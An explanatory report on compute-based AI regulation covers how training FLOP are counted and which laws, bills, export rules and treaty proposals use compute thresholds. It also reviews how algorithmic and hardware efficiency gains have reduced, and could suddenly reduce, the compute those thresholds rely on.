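# How much more efficient AI can become, and what a sudden gain would do to oversight based on computing power

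## What is compute-based oversight, and which efficiency gains matter to it?

Compute-based oversight is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that goes into it. It has two main forms. A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic used to train a model, above which the developer faces legal duties or prohibitions. Under chip control, governments decide who may buy, hold or use the specialised processors that do the arithmetic, and for what. Both rely on a dangerous AI system taking a great deal of computation to make. If that stopped being true, their effectiveness would depend partly on whether the efficiency gains came from better algorithms or better chips.

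### Training and running a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Developers set the parameters in stages, the longest of which has usually been pretraining. In pretraining, the model processes enormous quantities of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token. The training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text outside the training data, so a lower loss means better predictions.

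Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but does not make it a good assistant or programmer. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good answers or actions, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers use the term post-training for reinforcement learning and other refinements, such as fine-tuning on small specialised datasets.

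Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a user's question, with its parameters fixed. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but popular models answer many questions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Developers can also substitute one kind of compute for the other. For example, running the same prompt several times and keeping the best result raises performance without further training.

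### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed.

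For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of six from the underlying matrix multiplications. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. In training, the program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes another 4 FLOP. Running the finished model needs only the first 2.

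For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knows nothing about the model can reach a similar figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. According to *Estimation*, documentation from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, that share is typically 30–50% in large runs. At 40%, training the example model would take 10,000 A100 chips about eight weeks. For comparison, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

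Counting operations requires some conventions. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token, and Epoch counts only those active parameters. Chips can also work with less precise numbers, which lets them do more operations per second. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally whatever their precision, and Epoch does the same. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate from the hardware or from the architecture, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size matters little when the models being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

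Deciding which computation to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because the fine-tuning they knew of usually used about 1% as much compute. European law uses the cumulative amount, including later stages. The European approach has held up better because developers were increasingly getting their improvements from post-training by 2026, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. A count that stops at pretraining now leaves out more of what makes a model capable than it did in 2024.

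### Why regulators chose compute

Oversight can be based on computing power mainly because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to training compute, model size and the amount of data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these laws are regular enough for a developer to estimate the benefit of a larger run before paying for it.

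Training compute predicts capability better among frontier models than across all models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier, among the best models of their time. Away from the frontier, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match models at the 90th percentile. Training compute is thus a good guide to which models are likely to be the most capable in the world, but a poor way to rank two mid-sized models. That makes it better suited to a rule aimed at the frontier than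 to one aimed at a particular dangerous skill.

Compute also has practical merits, on which Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI largely agree. It is a single number, and developers can calculate it before training starts because they have to plan the run and its budget anyway. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still being developed. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test. They can rarely prove that a capability is absent, and a developer could choose tests that make its model look safe.

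Outsiders can also check the figure. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, often rented from a few big cloud companies. Those companies already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP without examining the model's design or data. Checking is easier for declared runs. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the European Commission, treats detecting undeclared runs as a separate problem.

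Avoiding the rule by using less compute is unattractive because, with a given method, it produces a worse model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶. Their estimates assume a rental price they call rather optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

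Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. For example, some specialised biological models could help design pathogens, yet such models generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose ones do. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to serve only as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, with safeguards chosen according to the test results. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly explains that lawmakers adopted the measure because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

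### Effective compute

Less compute means a worse model only if the method stays the same. Researchers keep finding better architectures, training procedures and ways to choose data, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields.

Effective compute puts the two together:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, when A equals 1. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2023, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. It should perform about as well as a run ten times larger would have in 2023. Economists adjust prices for inflation in a similar way.

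A simple model of capability shows where the product comes from. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score and found that the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If better methods raise b by Δb from its reference-year value, b₀, a developer can reach the old score with A = e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The equation then becomes capability = k × ln(A × C) + b₀, so the score depends only on effective compute, A × C.

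Treating A as one number is a simplification. Ho and colleagues point out that progress might also change k, so that a new method would reduce the compute needed by a different factor at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the effect is large, and that much of the measured progress may reflect larger training runs more than steady invention. A scale-dependent gain is one that grows with training compute. It helps a developer with a huge cluster far more than one with a few hundred chips.

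Effective compute tracks capability better than raw FLOP do, so some people have proposed using it to set thresholds. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. A regulator would first have to choose a performance measure and the stage of development at which to apply it, and would then need inside knowledge of the developer's methods. Effective compute could also be calculated only after training, so regulators would lose one of the main advantages of counting FLOP, which can be estimated beforehand.

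For a fixed capability, the same idea gives a rule for how the requirement shrinks. If the compute needed halves every h months, and it starts at C₀, then after t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

A tenfold fall takes h × log₂(10), or about 3.32 × h. In one widely used estimate for language models, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, h is 8 months. At that pace, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months and a hundredfold in about 53. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ a little over two years from now. If h were 4 months, the tenfold fall would take about 13 months.

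The formula describes a smooth decline, which a regulator can plan for by revising a threshold on a schedule. A sudden gain that multiplied A by ten would compress 27 months of ordinary decline into a few weeks.

### Better algorithms and better chips

Better chips also make training cheaper. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP a chip delivers per dollar or per joule of energy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions, with hardware turning dollars into FLOP and algorithms turning FLOP into performance. A compute threshold applies to the number of FLOP. Better hardware changes what those FLOP cost but, unlike better algorithms, doesn't change how many a capability needs.

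To illustrate with Heim and Koessler's prices, suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the law sets its threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | Training compute | Computing bill | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million | Yes |
| Chips ten times cheaper per FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | $7 million | Yes |
| Algorithms ten times more efficient | 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million | No |

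A better algorithm and cheaper chips can save a developer the same amount of money, but only the better algorithm can bring the model below the law's compute threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to cross the threshold, so the regulator has more of them to supervise. European law mentions "increased hardware efficiency" alongside algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise its threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect this is a misunderstanding, because cheaper training doesn't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more dangerous.

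Better chips and better algorithms both weaken chip controls. If each new chip does ten times the work, a buyer needs a tenth as many, and a smaller order is easier to hide or smuggle. But the new chips still have to be manufactured and sold, which gives a government a chance to restrict them. Governments don't get that chance with a better algorithm, because it can run on chips the buyer already has and spread as a published paper or a file of code.

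The two kinds of gain do not correspond exactly to software and hardware. Better software can raise the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, say from 30% to 50%. This cuts chip-time by 40% but leaves the FLOP count unchanged, so it has the same effect on a threshold as a better chip. Shorter number formats have a similar effect under the equal-counting convention, and Pilz and colleagues report that hardware support for them has improved price performance by up to tenfold.

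Both kinds of progress also help whoever is already ahead. Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given performance the access effect, which lets a small laboratory reach last year's frontier for less. They call the rising performance available for a given budget the performance effect, which lets a large laboratory build something more capable without spending more. They argue that new dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to appear first among the biggest spenders, whom a compute threshold covers best, and to reach everyone else later. The delay depends on how fast efficiency improves.

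## Which rules depend on counting computation or controlling chips?

As of December 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws that single out AI models by their training compute. Bills in the US Congress would add federal rules, but none has passed. The main control on chips is American export licensing, which depends on a chip's performance and, since November, on whom a foreign data centre serves. No treaty limits training compute, although researchers have drafted several that would.

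| Instrument | Number | What it triggers | Status | Who can change the number, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | In force | European Commission; Parliament and Council then have three to six months to object |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force | State legislature, advised by a yearly review |
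| New York and Illinois frontier laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties similar to California's | Enacted | State legislatures |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; audits and outside assessment for bigger developers | Bill | Commerce Department, upwards only, at least 180 days after a final rule |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10²⁶ FLOP | Compulsory federal evaluation | Bill | Energy Secretary proposes, Congress must approve |
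| MONITOR Act | – | Approval before release | Bill | – |
| SAFE AI Act | – | Government testing, safety standards, power to block release | Discussion draft | – |
| US export licensing | Chip performance score of 4,800, or less for dense chips | Licence to export to China and some other countries | In force | Commerce Department, at once if it chooses |
| US rule on remote access | "Significant" computing power supplied to Chinese companies | Licence for the data centre's chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Commerce Department, at once if it chooses |

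### Thresholds already in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm particular to the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

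The EU also uses two smaller compute thresholds to determine who falls under its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model which generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

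The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power the legislators gave it. It consults experts from the member states and adopts the text, after which the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months or block the change. An uncontested amendment therefore takes several months from the first draft. In an urgent case, the Commission can designate a single model without changing the figure.

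The American figure of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had begun to use the same number. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI after training, lists the order's threshold as revoked and the European one as in force.

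California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers foundation models (broadly trained models that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report with each release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, though the law leaves its content largely to them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before the state commits to stricter rules.

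New York and Illinois followed California's approach. All three laws had been enacted by October 2026, and they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026. The state laws use revenue only to determine which frontier developers count as "large", whereas the federal draft would have applied a revenue test to every frontier developer.

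The state legislatures keep control of the compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The November 2026 review came during a dispute over a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Neither law requires cloud companies to check a developer's computation figure against their chip-hour records, though they are the companies best placed to do so. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered auditors and providers of computing power.

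### Bills before Congress

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations. The bill targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

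Crossing the compute line brings a developer into the lowest of three tiers. Membership of the upper two depends on money, added up over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency, incident reporting |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit |
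| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. It praises the lowest tier for having no revenue test, because the Great American AI Act would have let a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell train frontier models without any duties. But the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would still be exempt from the safety framework and the audit.

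Cheaper chips can also bring a developer below a spending test, though they don't affect whether it meets a compute threshold. A developer whose bill fell from $1.2 billion to $800 million would drop out of the large tier while training the same model.

The bill would require an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review its compute threshold at least every two years. The official would have to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but could only raise it. Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. An increase would go through the ordinary federal process of public comment and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

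The power to raise the threshold makes sense if the worry is that cheaper computation will bring unremarkable models under the rules, and that a regulator will need a way to exempt their developers. The drafters addressed that problem but left Congress to handle the opposite one, in which more efficient training lets powerful models fall below the threshold.

An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the new definition, whether stricter or looser, would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Developers above the threshold would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request.

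Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two further proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three at the start of December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's threshold would stay in force under any of them. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

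Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon after. The outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), uses the term "frontier models" but gives no compute figure. Hashim and colleagues' comparison likewise describes the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts by the powers they would create and gives no FLOP threshold for either.

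The SAFE AI Act could also lead to a different kind of compute limit. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Computing power is the most obvious such input, so the office could cap it without Congress choosing a number. It could also switch to measuring capabilities if compute became a poor guide. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

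### What the laws count as training

Which models a threshold covers depends on what computation the law counts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. SB 53's wording is nearly the same. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold, but pretraining alone would be below it.

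The preamble to the EU AI Act is broader still, counting computation used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training). Reinforcement learning also fits the description of such activities.

Some of the computation in these totals comes from running a model (inference), because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate answers. But none of the thresholds counts the computation used to run a finished model for its users, and none of the laws imposes a duty based on it. Ansari finds that the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's non-statutory code do not address inference. The definitions in SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act likewise cover only training and modification.

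That omission matters because inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Those figures are illustrative rather than experimental, so the real saving may be much smaller. Even a tenfold saving would take a model from just above the American threshold to just above the European one.

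### Export licences

American export controls classify the chip and leave aside the model that someone trains on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, scores chips by total processing performance:

score = top speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and certain other countries. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip has high performance for its area, which stops manufacturers from evading the rule by using many small chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so scores 4,992. The newer H100, at about 990 trillion, scores roughly 15,800.

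The score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes, so lower precision alone doesn't raise the score. A processor that doubles its speed by going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers scores the same as before. The equal-counting convention for training compute has no such correction.

Because the licence applies to the hardware, it restricts inference as much as training, and the government doesn't need to know what a buyer will compute or how efficiently. In January 2025 the bureau combined the two approaches in a rule that would also have required licences to export unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

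Under the older licences, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licensing therefore depends on who uses the computing power as well as where the chips are.

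Export rules can change far faster than the thresholds in AI law. Congress exempted them from the usual requirement of notice and public comment, so the bureau can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The bureau can loosen controls as easily as it tightens them. In January 2026 it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of some chips with scores up to 21,000, more than four times the level at which a licence is required.

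### Proposed treaties

Existing laws attach duties to large training runs, but researchers who want an international limit on AI development would prohibit them. The ceilings they propose range from 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the European and the American thresholds, to 10²⁷ FLOP, above both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined eight such proposals. Four specify thresholds: a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The other four concentrate on verification and don't specify a threshold.

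| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Clusters prohibited above | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

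"Regulated" means monitored in Scher and colleagues' agreement and licensed in the other two that use the category. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, which would prevent a developer from improving an existing model through a large amount of reinforcement learning. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, however much compute it uses.

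The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million and 10²⁴ FLOP about $700,000. A ban at 10²⁷ would leave today's largest developers considerable room, since the first model known to have passed 10²⁶ did so only in February 2025. A ban at 10²⁴ would forbid training runs that many universities could afford, and monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $7,000.

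Limits on a cluster's speed determine how quickly anyone could reach a prohibited total of computation. A cluster at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s, would need around 290 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran at 40% of its top speed. Miotti and colleagues' limit is a tenth as high, so the same run would take about eight years. Unlike the training thresholds, these speed limits would also restrict large-scale inference, because they apply to any use of the cluster.

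The same arithmetic explains Scher and colleagues' figure of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of top speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would take five years to reach 10²⁴. Smaller, unmonitored clusters could still train small models, but a prohibited run would take longer than most developers would wait, unless they linked several clusters together.

To enforce such numbers, governments would have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that seven of the eight proposals include a register of chip locations and six would track chips from production. Two proposals, one by Scher and colleagues and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would also cap chip production. Only the proposal by Scher and colleagues would gather existing chips into monitored facilities. This would be much more intrusive than export licensing, and its success would depend on finding every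 cluster of more than 16 chips.

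## How fast has efficiency improved so far?

The thresholds in these laws and treaties stay fixed until someone changes them, while the training compute needed for any given capability has kept falling. For language models, estimates tend to put the fall at about threefold a year if capability is measured by pretraining loss, and at tenfold or more if it is measured by test scores. These estimates are all rough because researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They infer it by comparing models of different ages, and the result depends a good deal on which models they compare and how.

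### Image recognition, 2012–2019

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to find how little compute later methods need to reproduce an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. On a standard test, the correct label was among AlexNet's five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute open-source versions of later networks each needed to reach the same accuracy.

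Training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match its performance, GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The compute required halved every 15 or 16 months. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, though over shorter periods. According to OpenAI, a 2017 translation model matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached its predecessor's level one year later with an eighth of the compute.

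This method needs few assumptions, but it yields few data points and counts only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. It also measures progress only from when a capability first appears. Before AlexNet, reaching that accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44× excludes the advances that reduced that amount to a feasible level. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought their figure might strongly understate algorithmic progress in the period.

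### A fitted law for language models

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that someone had tested on one of three standard collections of text, and found the size, data and date they needed for about 230. They then took a standard scaling law and added terms for the year:

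L = L₀ + P / (N^α × e^(pt)) + Q / (D^β × e^(qt))

- L is the model's loss, and t is the number of years since a reference year.
- L₀ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty.
- P / N^α is the error that comes from having only N parameters. It shrinks as the model grows, at a speed set by α.
- Q / D^β is the error that comes from having only D tokens of training data, and β sets how fast it shrinks.
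- e^(pt) and e^(qt) are the year terms. They reduce the two errors as time passes, so a model of the same size with the same amount of data does better if someone trains it later.

The constants P, Q, α, β, p and q come from fitting the formula to the data. According to the fitted law, a model trained t years after the reference year performs as if it had N × e^(pt/α) parameters. This effective size doubles every T_N = (α/p) × ln 2 years, and the effective amount of data doubles every T_D = (β/q) × ln 2 years. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add up:

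1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The central estimate of the halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore fell about 2.8-fold each year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The widely used 8-month halving time comes from this estimate. Over the same period, growth in compute improved the models more than better algorithms did.

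Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in those results, but versions in which the exponents α and β could change did almost as well. The researchers therefore couldn't tell from the data whether new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale or a larger proportion in large runs.

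The formula also assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result, because developers with the most compute may also have the best methods. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, calls the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), and accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho still thinks the compute needed for a given level of performance probably falls severalfold each year, because different methods support this.

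### Which inventions produced the gains

People who set computing thresholds would like to know whether the gains came from a steady supply of small inventions, available to everyone, or from a few large ones. Ho and colleagues' rate implied a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tried to account for that total by measuring the contributions of individual inventions, but the known ones seemed too small to produce it.

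Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models have used since its invention in 2017. A transformer can use any earlier token directly. They replaced one modern feature at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern feature | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
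| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| "Rotary" method of marking each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

The savings were smaller still when features were tested together. When the experimenters put back four old features at once, the model lost 1.33× in efficiency rather than the 3.55× expected from the separate results. Testing features one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The experimenters compare this to fitting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

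Next they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. The amount by which loss exceeded a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a saving of about 77×. A transformer with older features had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the newer features appear to help by a similar factor at every size.

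The other large gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later a DeepMind team, with a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the second rule saves at the same loss. Applied at three scales, it gives a clear case of a scale-dependent gain:

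| Training compute under the 2020 rule | Model under the 2020 rule | Model of equal cost under the 2022 rule | Compute saved by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8 billion parameters, 91 billion tokens | About 2× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | About 7× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 120 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | About 46× |

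At 10²¹ FLOP, the old rule is somewhat wasteful, and a small laboratory that abandons it halves its bill. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, the old rule produces a very large model trained on far too little text. Switching to the better rule at that scale would help a developer as much as a cluster 46 times larger, though it is the same change and costs nothing to adopt. The bottom row is a calculated saving, not a historical one, because the better rule was public by the time developers trained at that scale.

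For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352× from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, 3.7× from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6× from everything else they included. Together these multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two gains depend on the scale of training, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have improved efficiency by only about 20×. Most of the measured progress therefore went to developers who were also buying more chips.

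The exact total is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, and Epoch AI criticises the study for projecting its results across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360× could be anything from 485× to 35,860×. But the two changes still made up most of the gain in every version that Gundlach and colleagues tried. The study's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000×. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or error might explain the gap.

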